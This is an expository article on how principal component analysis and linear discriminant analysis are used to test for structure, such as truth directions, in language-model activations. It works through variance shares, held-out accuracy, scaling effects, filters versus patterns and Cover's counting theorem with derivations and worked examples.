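# Linear discriminant projections and PCA as tests of structure in learned latent spaces

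## The two projections and the two scores

Principal component analysis (PCA) and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) are standard methods for reducing high-dimensional data to a few dimensions, and researchers now apply both to language models. PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most. LDA also uses a class label for each data point, and finds the directions that best separate the classes relative to the spread within each class. Karl Pearson described PCA in 1901, and Harold Hotelling developed it further in 1933. Ronald Fisher published the linear discriminant for two classes in 1936, and C. R. Rao extended it to more than two in 1948.

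Researchers typically use both methods to test whether a trained neural network's internal space is organised by some property, such as the truth of a statement, the grammatical class of a word, or the model's habit of flattering its user (sycophancy). They commonly judge this by two scores, the accuracy of a classifier on fresh data after an LDA projection and the share of the total variance that the leading principal components capture. The scores measure different things, and either can be high while the other is low.

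### Activations, labels and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The vector space these activations occupy at a chosen layer is a latent space. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. They gave it statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded the activations at the final token, which was always the full stop. In such a model, a token's activations can depend only on the text up to that point, so only the final token's activations can reflect the whole sentence.

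Each statement is also labelled true or false, so a few hundred statements give a few hundred labelled points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $n$ is the number of points and $C$ is the number of classes, which is two in this example.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict the label from the activations while the network itself stays fixed. The probe of Poulis and colleagues first subtracts the average training activation, leaving a centred vector $\tilde h$, and then computes

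$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w^\top \tilde h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training sets the 4,096 weights in $w$, and they call $w$ the truth direction at that layer.

Other methods find different directions in the same activations. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four probes on true and false statements. Logistic regression (the type just described) and a linear support vector machine scored highest, and a small neural network did worse. The simplest probe uses the line between the mean of the true points and the mean of the false ones, and it reached reasonable accuracy. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) pairs nearly identical statements that differ in truth value, subtracts one activation from the other and takes the leading direction of the differences. "The truth direction" therefore always means the direction that a particular procedure found, and PCA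 and LDA are two more procedures for finding directions.

### PCA: directions of greatest variance

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the activations and $\mu$ their mean. The total scatter matrix is

$$S_T=\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top ,$$

which is $n$ times the covariance matrix. For a direction $u$ of length one, $u^\top S_T u$ is the sum of the squared positions of the centred points along $u$. PCA picks the $u$ that makes this as large as possible, subject to $u^\top u=1$. (Without the constraint one could raise the value for ever by lengthening $u$.)

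Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley (2019), in *Eigenvalue and Generalized Eigenvalue Problems*, give the short derivation. Set the derivative of $u^\top S_T u-\lambda(u^\top u-1)$ to zero, and the result is

$$S_T u=\lambda u .$$

The best direction, which PCA finds without using the labels, is thus an eigenvector of the total scatter, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scatter along it. Each later component is the best direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These directions also minimise the squared error of rebuilding the points from their projections, because that error equals the scatter the projection does not capture.

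The variance share of the first $k$ components is the sum of their eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The definition extends to any $k$-dimensional subspace. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span it, then

$$V(Q)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(Q^\top S_T Q)}{\operatorname{tr}(S_T)},$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the diagonal entries. Fisher's iris data make a familiar example: 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements each. Faouzi and Colliot (2023), in *Classic machine learning methods*, report that the first component alone holds 92.46 per cent of the variance.

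PCA depends on the units of the measurements, as *A Sensor Data Fusion System Based on k-Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* points out, so rescaling a few dimensions can change both the components and the share of variance each one explains. Papers also differ in which variance they use as the denominator. Poulis and colleagues report that one direction at layer 7 explains about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, and this figure gives no estimate of the direction's share of the total variance.

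### LDA: directions of greatest separation

LDA needs the labels. Write $\mu_c$ for the mean of class $c$ and $n_c$ for the number of points in it, and define

$$S_W=\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}(x_i-\mu_c)(x_i-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad S_B=\sum_{c} n_c(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top .$$

The within-class scatter $S_W$ measures how far the points lie from their own class mean. The between-class scatter $S_B$ measures how far the class means lie from the overall mean. Together they make up the total:

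$$S_T=S_W+S_B .$$

To see this, split each point's deviation into two steps, $x_i-\mu=(x_i-\mu_c)+(\mu_c-\mu)$, and multiply out. The cross terms vanish because the deviations $x_i-\mu_c$ sum to zero inside each class. The weights $n_c$ matter here. *lfda* (2016), which describes a software package for discriminant analysis, includes them. Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley (2019), in *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, also give a common variant without them, for which the sum fails. (If the classes are equal in size, the variant still yields the same directions, since only a constant factor changes.)

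LDA maximises the ratio of the two scatters along a direction $w$, known as the Fisher criterion:

$$J(w)=\frac{w^\top S_B w}{w^\top S_W w}, \qquad\text{which leads to}\qquad S_B w=\lambda S_W w .$$

This generalised eigenvalue problem has the same form as the one for PCA, except that a second matrix replaces the identity matrix and $\lambda$ now equals the ratio $J(w)$. Researchers also use such a ratio without any projection to decide which layer to study, although Poulis and colleagues found that it peaks at different layers for different tasks.

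LDA and PCA both maximise the total scatter, as Ghojogh and colleagues stress, but under different constraints. PCA fixes the length of the direction ($u^\top u=1$), while LDA fixes the within-class scatter ($w^\top S_W w=1$). For LDA, this follows from substituting $S_B=S_T-S_W$, which turns $J(w)$ into $w^\top S_T w/w^\top S_W w-1$, where the constant does not affect which $w$ is best. LDA is therefore equivalent to rescaling the space so that $S_W$ becomes the identity (whitening) and then running ordinary PCA. Depending on how the classes spread, the PCA and LDA directions for the same data can be parallel, perpendicular or anything in between.

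The number of LDA directions has a hard limit. Two points lie on a line and three on a plane, and in general $C$ class means span at most $C-1$ dimensions. The matrix $S_B$ therefore has rank at most $C-1$, and every further eigenvalue is zero. For true and false statements there is exactly one discriminant direction, however many dimensions the latent space has. It also has a closed form. With two classes, $S_B w$ always points along $\mu_1-\mu_2$, so

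$$w\propto S_W^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

Without the factor $S_W^{-1}$ this would be the mean-difference direction. The factor turns $w$ away from directions in which both classes are widely spread.

That inverse exists only when $S_W$ has full rank, and the rank of $S_W$ is at most $n-C$. With 400 activations in 4,096 dimensions and two classes, the rank is at most 398, which leaves at least 3,698 dimensions with no within-class scatter. The ratio $J$ then generally has no finite maximum, even for labels assigned by coin toss. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, met this problem with 832 neurons recorded in monkeys and warned of severe overfitting. The usual remedy, which they tried, is to blend the estimated within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ with the identity matrix, using $(1-\lambda)\Sigma_W+\lambda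 I$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. When $\lambda=1$, $\Sigma_W$ drops out and, with two classes, LDA returns the mean-difference direction.

### From projections to scores

Held-out accuracy is the fraction of points that a classifier labels correctly when neither the projection nor the classifier was fitted on those points. For example, given 500 statements, half of them true, we set 100 aside at random. We use the other 400 to compute the scatter matrices and the direction $w$, project them onto $w$ to get one number per statement, and choose a threshold on that number. We then project the 100 onto $w$ and count how many the threshold classifies correctly. In-sample separation is the gap between the classes measured on the 400 statements used for fitting, and LDA maximizes that separation.

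An accuracy also needs to be compared with what guessing would give. With 100 test points split evenly between two classes, guessing scores between about 40 and 60 per cent nineteen times in twenty. When the classes are unbalanced, a useless classifier can have a high accuracy. Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, classified molecules as toxic or non-toxic from a PCA map, and the classifier called every molecule non-toxic, the majority class, so its accuracy was the majority's share of the data. Poulis and colleagues avoid this problem by using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing whatever the class balance. Choosing the best of many layers also inflates a score, and *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* allows for this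 with a permutation null, a baseline from data with shuffled labels.

Computing a variance share takes more care for LDA than for PCA. Kobak and colleagues write that LDA offers no useful measure of explained variance, since it supplies axes for reading out a class but none for reconstructing the data. $V(Q)$ can still measure how much of the total variance lies in the subspace that the discriminant directions span. With three or more classes, these directions are generally not perpendicular, so one has to replace them with a perpendicular set spanning the same subspace before applying the formula. The LDA eigenvalues can't replace $V(Q)$, because the contribution of each dimension that Faouzi and Colliot note they indicate is a contribution to class separation. With two classes, the single non-zero eigenvalue makes up 100 per cent of the sum whatever the data.

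### Four numbers instead of two

A paper that reports 95 per cent held-out accuracy after LDA and 12 per cent of the variance on the first principal component cannot conclude from these figures that LDA has found an organisation by truth that PCA missed, because it is comparing the accuracy of one projection with the variance of another. Comparing both projections on variance share, or both on between-to-within ratio, would also reveal little. By definition, for a given number of dimensions, no projection captures more of the variance in the data used for fitting than PCA, and none has a larger between-to-within ratio on those data than LDA. This holds for any data, including noise.

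Jorgensen and colleagues write the two aims as separate terms of one loss, with weight $\alpha$ on the error in rebuilding the data and weight $1-\alpha$ on the error in predicting the classes. A low error on one term does not guarantee a low error on the other. The method is PCA when $\alpha=1$. When $\alpha=0$, only the error in predicting the classes counts, and on the toxicity data the resulting map looked very much like the one from LDA.

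The remedy is to compute both scores for both projections, using the same number of dimensions (normally $C-1$), data split and classifier type.

| Projection | Variance share | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, $k$ directions | The largest possible on the fitting data | No guarantee; the labels played no part in choosing the directions |
| LDA, $k$ directions | At most equal to PCA's on the fitting data, and sometimes close to zero | No guarantee; the optimum concerns the ratio $J$ on the fitting data only |

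The imagined paper omits the two informative numbers, which are the accuracy of a classifier on the first principal component and the share of variance along the LDA direction. If the classifier on the first principal component also reaches 95 per cent, the direction of greatest variance already separates true statements from false ones, and LDA has added little. If it stays near 50 per cent while the LDA direction holds 0.1 per cent of the variance, a linear classifier can still separate them using the network's activations, but along a direction in which the activations hardly vary.

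### What "structure" can mean

Much of the confusion over these scores comes from the word "structure", which covers at least three claims about a latent space.

The weakest is that the labels are *decodable*: a classifier can predict them from new activations. Held-out accuracy measures this directly.

A stronger claim is that the labels are *dominant*, meaning that they account for much of the variation. The natural measure is $\operatorname{tr}(S_B)/\operatorname{tr}(S_T)$, the between-class share of the total scatter. PCA ignores labels, so a first component with 60 per cent of the variance might reflect topic, sentence length or a handful of extreme dimensions. PCA's variance shares still put an upper limit on the ratio, because all of $S_B$ lies within $C-1$ dimensions and no $C-1$ dimensions hold more scatter than the leading $C-1$ components. In the imagined paper, the difference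 between the true and false means therefore accounts for at most 12 per cent of the variance. *Roweis Discriminant Analysis* (2019) mentions a similar ratio, a version of the Fisher criterion with $S_T$ in the denominator, but it counts only the scatter inside the subspace onto which the data are projected. It can therefore be high for a direction that holds almost none of the total scatter, provided the labels account for nearly all the variation along that direction.

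The third claim is that the points are *clustered*, meaning that they fall into separate groups that someone could find without the labels. This does not follow from the other two claims. If points are spread evenly along a line and labelled by which side of the midpoint they fall on, the labels are perfectly decodable and account for three quarters of the variance, yet there is no gap between the two halves. Conversely, activations might form tight clusters by topic, with true and false statements mixed evenly inside each one. Testing for clusters requires a method that works without labels, such as k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of several centres and moves each centre to the mean of its points. However, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, and k-means with two clusters will divide even the evenly spread line in two.

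## What the mathematics says when data are unlimited

If a researcher had enough activations to know the class means and covariances exactly, no projection could fit noise, and accuracy on the fitting data would equal held-out accuracy. PCA and LDA could still lead to opposite conclusions, because rescaling the axes changes their shares of the variance but not the best achievable accuracy.

### The best possible accuracy

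The textbook model has two equally common classes. Both are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma_W$, and their means are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Let $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_2$.

Projecting onto a direction $w$ turns each cloud into a bell curve on a line. The centres of the two curves lie $|w^\top\delta|$ apart, and both curves have standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_W w}$. The best threshold is halfway between the centres, so a point lands on the correct side unless it strays more than half the gap towards the other class. This gives

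$$\text{accuracy}(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{|w^\top\delta|}{2\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_W w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Fan, Feng and Tong (2010), in *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space*, give the same formula without the 2, because they define their difference vector as half of $\delta$.

For classes of equal size, the expression inside $\Phi$ is the square root of the Fisher criterion $J(w)$. In this model, then, the direction that maximises $J$ also maximises accuracy, which is not true in general. To find the maximum, substitute $v=\Sigma_W^{1/2}w$. The ratio becomes

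$$\frac{|w^\top\delta|}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_W w}}=\frac{|v^\top\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\delta|}{\lVert v\rVert}\le\lVert\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\delta\rVert=\Delta,\qquad \Delta^2=\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta .$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and it becomes an equality when $v$ points along $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\delta$, which gives the LDA direction, $w\propto\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$. The Mahalanobis distance $\Delta$ is the distance between the means in within-class standard deviations, and the best accuracy is $\Phi(\Delta/2)$. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (Fang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) notes that this is the Bayes limit, so no classifier can beat it, even one that uses all $d$ dimensions. In this model, projecting the data to a single number loses no information about the class.

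A distance of $\Delta=1$ gives 69.1 per cent accuracy, $\Delta=2$ gives 84.1 per cent and $\Delta=4$ gives 97.7 per cent. When the axes are uncorrelated within each class, $\Delta^2$ is the sum over axes of the squared gap divided by the variance, so many weak axes can together separate the classes well. For example, a hundred axes that would each classify at 58 per cent (a gap of 0.4 standard deviations) together give $\Delta^2=100\times0.16=16$, and so 97.7 per cent accuracy. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, accuracy along the discriminant direction can therefore be high even when the classes barely differ on any single axis.

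Two assumptions matter here. The first is equal class sizes. Bing and Wegkamp (2022), in *Optimal Discriminant Analysis in High-Dimensional Latent Factor Models*, give the general version for classes with probabilities $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, where $\pi_1$ is the larger. The best threshold moves from the midpoint towards the rarer class by $t=\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)/\Delta$ within-class standard deviations, and the best accuracy becomes

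$$\pi_1\,\Phi(\Delta/2+t)+\pi_0\,\Phi(\Delta/2-t).$$

With an 80/20 split and $\Delta=1$, this comes to 81.4 per cent, which is only 1.4 points better than always guessing the larger class. The 69.1 per cent for equal classes is 19.1 points better than guessing.

The other assumption is a shared covariance. Without it, the projected classes have different standard deviations, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and the threshold that gives both classes the same error rate has an accuracy of $\Phi(|w^\top\delta|/(\sigma_1+\sigma_2))$. Anderson and Bahadur (1962) derived the best linear rules for this case in *Classification into two Multivariate Normal Distributions with Different Covariance Matrices*. A linear rule may then be much less accurate than the best rule overall. In *Geometric Dimensionality Reduction for Subsequent Classification*, Vogelstein, Bridgeford and colleagues (2017) simulated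 two classes with the same mean that spread along perpendicular directions, forming a cross. Here $\delta=0$, so no linear projection separates the means, but a classifier with a curved boundary could tell the classes apart.

### A worked example with two axes

Take a space with two axes that are uncorrelated within each class. Axis 1 has variance 100 and no class difference. On axis 2, the class means are at $+1$ and $-1$, and the standard deviation within each class is 0.5. In symbols,

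$$\Sigma_W=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \delta=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The total variance on axis 2 is $0.25+1=1.25$, since the class means add a variance of 1. Axis 1 holds 98.8 per cent of the whole space's variance of 101.25, and axis 2 holds 1.2 per cent. The first principal component is therefore axis 1, along which the two classes are identical, and classifying from it gives an accuracy of $\Phi(0)$, or 50 per cent.

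The LDA direction is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta=(0,8)^\top$, which is axis 2. The distance is given by $\Delta^2=2^2/0.25=16$, so $\Delta=4$ and the accuracy is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7 per cent. Intermediate directions show how quickly accuracy falls as $w$ turns towards the high-variance axis:

| Angle between $w$ and axis 2 | Variance share along $w$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (LDA) | 1.2% | 97.7% |
| 5° | 2.0% | 83.9% |
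| 10° | 4.2% | 70.7% |
| 45° | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| 90° (first principal component) | 98.8% | 50.0% |

A five-degree error in the direction lowers accuracy by nearly 14 points, because even a small component along axis 1 adds a lot of irrelevant variation. With finite data, the direction always contains some such error. Over this range, variance share and accuracy move in opposite directions.

Multiplying every value on axis 2 by 20 moves the class means to $+20$ and $-20$ and raises the within-class standard deviation to 10. The variance on axis 2 is then $100+400=500$ out of a total of 600, so its share rises from 1.2 to 83 per cent. The distance is still $\Delta=40/10=4$, and the best accuracy is still 97.7 per cent. Axis 2 is now the first principal component, so a classifier on that component does as well as LDA.

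The PCA result changes abruptly when the variance along axis 2 overtakes that along axis 1, which happens when the multiplier $s$ satisfies $1.25s^2>100$, or exceeds about 8.9. With a multiplier of 8, axis 2 holds 44 per cent of the variance and the first principal component classifies with 50 per cent accuracy. With a multiplier of 9, axis 2 holds just over half the variance and accuracy rises to 97.7 per cent.

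The between-class share of the variance, the natural measure of whether the labels dominate, also depends on the scale. Rescaling the axes raises it from 1 per cent (1 out of 101.25) to 67 per cent (400 out of 600). A claim that truth or sycophancy "accounts for much of the variation" therefore always depends on the units chosen for the axes.

### Invariance, and when scale matters

The same holds for any invertible linear map. Suppose $x'=Mx$. Then the mean difference becomes $M\delta$, the within-class covariance becomes $M\Sigma_W M^\top$, and

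$$\Delta'^2=(M\delta)^\top(M\Sigma_W M^\top)^{-1}(M\delta)=\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta=\Delta^2 .$$

This does not depend on the Gaussian model. For any weights $w$ in the old space, the weights $w'=(M^{-1})^\top w$ give $w'^\top x'=w^\top x$, so every point gets the same score in both spaces. Linear classifiers can therefore reach the same accuracies in both.

Only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale preserve variance shares. Whitening the total covariance, for instance, gives every direction the same variance, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions each direction holds 0.024 per cent of the total. For any two classes with different means, one can stretch the space until a single direction that separates them holds nearly all the variance, or squeeze it until that direction holds nearly none.

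Training fixes the scale of a network's activations, but whether that scale means anything depends on what the network does with the activations next. If it next multiplies them by a weight matrix $U$, the scale is largely arbitrary. Replacing $x$ with $Mx$ and $U$ with $UM^{-1}$ leaves the product $Ux$ unchanged, so two networks that compute the same function could have very different variance shares. Bing and Wegkamp make the equivalent point about their statistical model, in which a few hidden factors generate the observed data. Any invertible map applied to the factors can be undone in the matrix that connects them to the data, so it is impossible to determine the factors' scale from the data.

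Other operations remove some of this freedom. Many language models divide each activation vector by its length before passing it to the next layer. In the worked example, a point at 10 on axis 1 and 1 on axis 2 has length about 10, so its value on axis 2 shrinks to about 0.1. A point at 1 on both axes keeps about 0.7. The division doesn't change the sign on axis 2, so a threshold at zero still works, but a point's position on the high-variance axis now affects how strongly the class signal reaches the next layer.

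Scale also matters if something adds noise of a fixed size after the activation is computed, as rounding in low-precision arithmetic can. Bing and Wegkamp show that the accuracy lost to such noise shrinks as the variance of the hidden factors grows relative to the noise. In the example, adding noise of variance 1 to both axes lowers the best accuracy from 97.7 to 81.4 per cent if axis 2 has not been stretched, but leaves it at almost exactly 97.7 per cent if it has.

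Finally, the probe may depend on scale. A penalty on large weights makes the probe rely less on directions of small variance, because it needs large weights to read them. Blending $\Sigma_W$ with the identity matrix, the usual remedy when LDA has too few points, has the same effect because the identity matrix gives equal weight to one unit on every axis. Methods based on ordinary distances, such as k-means, are also sensitive to scale.

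A small variance share is weak evidence that a network does not use a direction, because a later layer can compensate with large weights. Testing whether it does requires examining those weights or changing the activations and observing the output.

### When PCA and LDA find the same subspace

PCA works with the total covariance, which for two equal classes is

$$\Sigma_T=\Sigma_W+\tfrac14\,\delta\delta^\top .$$

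Suppose the within-class covariance is spherical, so that $\Sigma_W=\sigma^2I$. LDA and PCA then both return the mean-difference direction $\delta$. PCA does so because the variance is $\sigma^2+\lVert\delta\rVert^2/4$ along $\delta$ and only $\sigma^2$ in every perpendicular direction. Likewise, if the means of $C$ classes span $C-1$ dimensions, the leading $C-1$ principal components span the same subspace as the discriminant directions.

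With unlimited data and spherical clouds, this agreement holds however close together the means are, but the first principal component can still account for only a small share of the variance. In 4,096 dimensions with $\sigma=1$ and $\Delta=4$, it classifies points with 97.7 per cent accuracy but accounts for only $5/4100$, or 0.12 per cent, of the variance. A researcher who looked only at that share would probably dismiss the component.

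When the clouds are not spherical, the LDA direction and the first principal component generally agree closely only if two conditions hold. First, the within-class variance must be similar in all directions, which keeps the LDA direction near $\delta$, the difference between the class means. The angle between the LDA direction and $\delta$ is at most 19.5 degrees if the largest within-class variance is twice the smallest, but it can reach 55 degrees if the largest is ten times the smallest. Second, the means must be far enough apart for $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/4$ to outweigh the differences among the within-class variances, which turns the first principal component towards $\delta$.

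Moving the class means further apart along the same line brings the first principal component closer to $\delta$ but leaves the LDA direction unchanged, so the two directions need not converge. The accuracies do converge, because both projections eventually separate the classes almost perfectly.

PCA and LDA can also agree exactly when the clouds are not spherical. The difference $\delta$ between the class means must be an eigenvector of $\Sigma_W$, and the total variance along $\delta$ must exceed the variance along every other eigenvector. The two-axis example always meets the first requirement, but it meets the second only once axis 2 has been stretched about ninefold. Fan and colleagues show that the mean-difference direction is as accurate as the LDA direction only when $\delta$ is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance.

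They also estimate how much worse the mean-difference direction separates the classes when that condition fails. In their example, half the within-class eigenvalues are ten times as large as the other half, and $\delta$ loads equally on all the eigenvectors. The squared distance along the LDA direction is then about three times the squared distance along $\delta$. They give error rates of 30.9 per cent for the mean-difference direction and 6.7 per cent for LDA, but the LDA figure comes from tripling the distance instead of its square. The correct error for LDA is about 19 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

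Some training procedures push a representation towards agreement between PCA and linear discriminants. In *The role of dimensionality reduction in linear classification*, Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán (2014) trained a nonlinear mapping jointly with a linear classifier. On data made of two interlocking spirals, a more flexible mapping made each class collapse further towards a single point, with the class centres far apart. Once the variation within classes has nearly vanished, differences between the class means account for almost all the variance, so PCA recovers the subspace containing those differences. One might expect something similar near the output of a network trained on the labels under study. Training a language model to predict the next token gives no such reason to expect the points in a middle layer to collapse by truth value.

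More often, LDA and PCA agree only in a weaker sense, where the class direction lies within the span of the leading components but is not the first component. In the model of Bing and Wegkamp, the observed data are $X=AZ+W$, where $Z$ contains a small number $K$ of hidden factors, $A$ is a fixed matrix and $W$ is noise. The class affects the data only through $Z$. If the factors produce much more variance than the noise, the first $K$ components capture nearly everything relevant to the class, and a linear classifier fitted on them approaches the best possible accuracy. Finding the class direction within those $K$ components still requires labels, and the argument fails if the class depends on a factor weaker than the noise.

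Vogelstein and colleagues use "LDA" to mean a projection onto the leading eigenvectors of the within-class covariance, which discards the class means, rather than Fisher's direction. With 100 points in 1,000 dimensions, both this method and PCA did well on their "stacked cigars" data, where the means differ along the direction of greatest variance. On their "trunk" data, where the axes with more variance have smaller class differences, the method performed at chance while PCA still found some of the useful axes. That failure is not evidence about Fisher's direction, which gives the best possible accuracy on both kinds of data when the covariances are known.

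### Leading components can miss the groups

Researchers often keep only the first few principal components before looking for groups. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal Distributions*, proved that this practice has no general justification. For a mixture of two Gaussian groups, Chang derived how much of the distance between the groups any subset of components retains. A component with a larger eigenvalue does not necessarily retain more. In one simulated dataset, the components with the largest and smallest eigenvalues contained the information about the groups, so dropping the last components would have lost some of it.

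The calculation is short for two equal groups. Let $a_k$ be the $k$th principal component and $\lambda_k$ its eigenvalue, here the variance along it. Define

$$\theta_k=\frac{(a_k^\top\delta)^2}{\lambda_k},$$

the squared gap between the groups along that component, divided by its total variance. For any set $K$ of components, add up the values to get $D_K^2=\sum_{k\in K}\theta_k$. The total variance includes the spread between the groups, and removing that contribution gives the distance that determines accuracy:

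$$\Delta_K^2=\frac{D_K^2}{1-D_K^2/4}.$$

In the two-axis example, $\theta$ is 0 for the first component and $4/1.25=3.2$ for the second, which gives $\Delta^2=3.2/0.2=16$ as before.

An invented example with five components shows what a cut-off can discard. The components have variances of 50, 25, 15, 9 and 1, so the first four hold 99 per cent of the total. The group means differ by 8 along the first component, by 1.4 along the last and not at all along the others. Then $\theta_1=64/50=1.28$ and $\theta_5=1.4^2/1=1.96$.

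| Components kept | Variance share | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 50% | 75.4% |
| First four | 99% | 75.4% |
| Last only | 1% | 83.7% |
| First and last | 51% | 98.1% |
| All five | 100% | 98.1% |

Keeping 99 per cent of the variance gives 75.4 per cent accuracy, and no later classifier can recover the loss. The last component alone classifies better than the first four together. The first and last combined classify much better than either alone, because they are strongly correlated within each group and each helps to cancel variation in the other.

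This result means that true and false statements might overlap completely on a plot of the first two components and still be almost perfectly separable in the full space. Chang also examined how rescaling the variables moves the information that separates the groups between components. A change of units can move it from the first component to the last.

### Discriminant weights and activation patterns

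In the worked example so far, the axes have been uncorrelated within each class, and the LDA direction has pointed along the axis on which the classes differ. When the axes are correlated, the weights in $w$ can be misleading. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using the case of researchers who read classifier weights as maps of where the brain processes something.

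In the simplest case, one sensor records a signal of interest plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, $x_1=s+d$, and a second sensor records only the disturbance, $x_2=d$. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are $(1,-1)$. The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second sensor records none of the signal.

A second example from Haufe and colleagues has two Gaussian classes with

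$$\delta=\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_W=\begin{pmatrix}1.02&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The classes do not differ on axis 2. Yet $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$ is proportional to $(1,2)$, so LDA gives axis 2 twice the weight of axis 1. The two axes share noise, with opposite signs: when noise pushes a point up on axis 1, it tends to push the point down on axis 2. The sum $x_1+2x_2$ therefore cancels much of it. The gap between the class means stays at 3, while the within-class variance falls from 1.02 to

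$$1.02+4(0.15)-4(0.30)=0.42 .$$

Accuracy rises from 93.1 per cent using axis 1 alone to 99.0 per cent, even though axis 2 alone gives 50.

Fan and colleagues give a general formula for this gain. If a second axis has no class difference but has correlation $\rho$ with the first within each class, including it multiplies $\Delta^2$ by $1/(1-\rho^2)$. With a correlation of 0.9, an accuracy of 84.1 per cent rises to 98.9 per cent. In a larger example, only 10 of 1,000 equally correlated features differed between the classes. A classifier that took the correlations into account came close to the accuracy of the full set by using those 10 features and any 10 of the others.

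Haufe and colleagues separate two vectors that are easy to confuse. A *filter* is the set of weights used to extract a signal from the data, such as $w$. A *pattern* describes how the signal appears in the data, axis by axis. For a single filter, the pattern is

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_T w}{w^\top\Sigma_T w},$$

which is the covariance of each axis with the extracted score, divided by the score's variance. Substituting the LDA weights gives $\Sigma_T\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta=(1+\Delta^2/4)\,\delta$. The pattern that belongs to the LDA direction is therefore just the mean-difference direction. In the example it is proportional to $(1,0)$, which correctly shows that the classes differ only on axis 1.

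The angle between the filter and the pattern here is 63 degrees, and their variance shares are very different:

| Direction | Variance share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LDA filter, $(1,2)$ | 15.6% | 99.0% |
| Pattern (mean difference), $(1,0)$ | 95.6% | 93.1% |
| First principal component | 96.4% | 92.6% |

A paper that reports "the variance along the truth direction" could thus give 16 or 96 per cent for the same data, depending on whether it uses the filter or the pattern. The filter's share is the variance of the readout after the filter has cancelled shared noise. The pattern's share is the variance along the line on which the class means differ, including any noise along that line. Whitening the within-class covariance first makes the filter and pattern point the same way, so their shares are equal.

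The same paper tested the distinction on simulated recordings from 64 sensors. Each mixture was 10 per cent signal, 60 per cent disturbance and 30 per cent other noise. Most of the filters had large weights in a region where only the disturbance was present. The patterns matched the true layout of the signal well and varied much less between simulated data sets. Making the filter sparse, so that most of its weights are zero, does not solve the problem, because a sparse filter can extract a signal that is present on many axes. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the conversion to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because raw weights can fall on sources used only to cancel noise.

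Patterns also have a limitation. Haufe and colleagues point out that the LDA pattern contains only information that one could get by computing the covariance of each axis with the label separately. Anything correlated with the label will therefore appear in the pattern. If the true statements in a data set are shorter than the false ones, the mean-difference direction will include sentence length along with truth, even with unlimited data.

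## Simulations on data with no groups

A projection fitted with labels picks up chance patterns in a finite sample along with any real difference between the classes. To measure the effect of chance, researchers run the method on data with meaningless labels, so that any separation comes from the method. When the data have more dimensions than points, LDA perfectly separates the meaningless classes in the data used for fitting, and methods that don't invert the covariance matrix can come close.

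### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

A linear classifier divides space with a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ points with two classes. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out how many of them a hyperplane can separate without error. The answer depends only on $n$ and $d$, provided the points are in general position. In a plane this means that no three points lie on one line, and random points from a continuous distribution meet the condition with probability one. For hyperplanes that need not pass through the origin, the count is

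$$A(n,d)=2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{i},$$

which *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives as the maximum for any set of points.

The proof adds one point at a time, as Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, does for hyperplanes through the origin. Take a labelling of $n$ points that some hyperplane separates, and add a new point. If a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so $A(n,d-1)$ labellings yield two, and

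$$A(n+1,d)=A(n,d)+A(n,d-1).$$

In a plane, a line can separate the two classes in all 8 labellings of three points, in 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and in 32 of the 64 labellings of six points.

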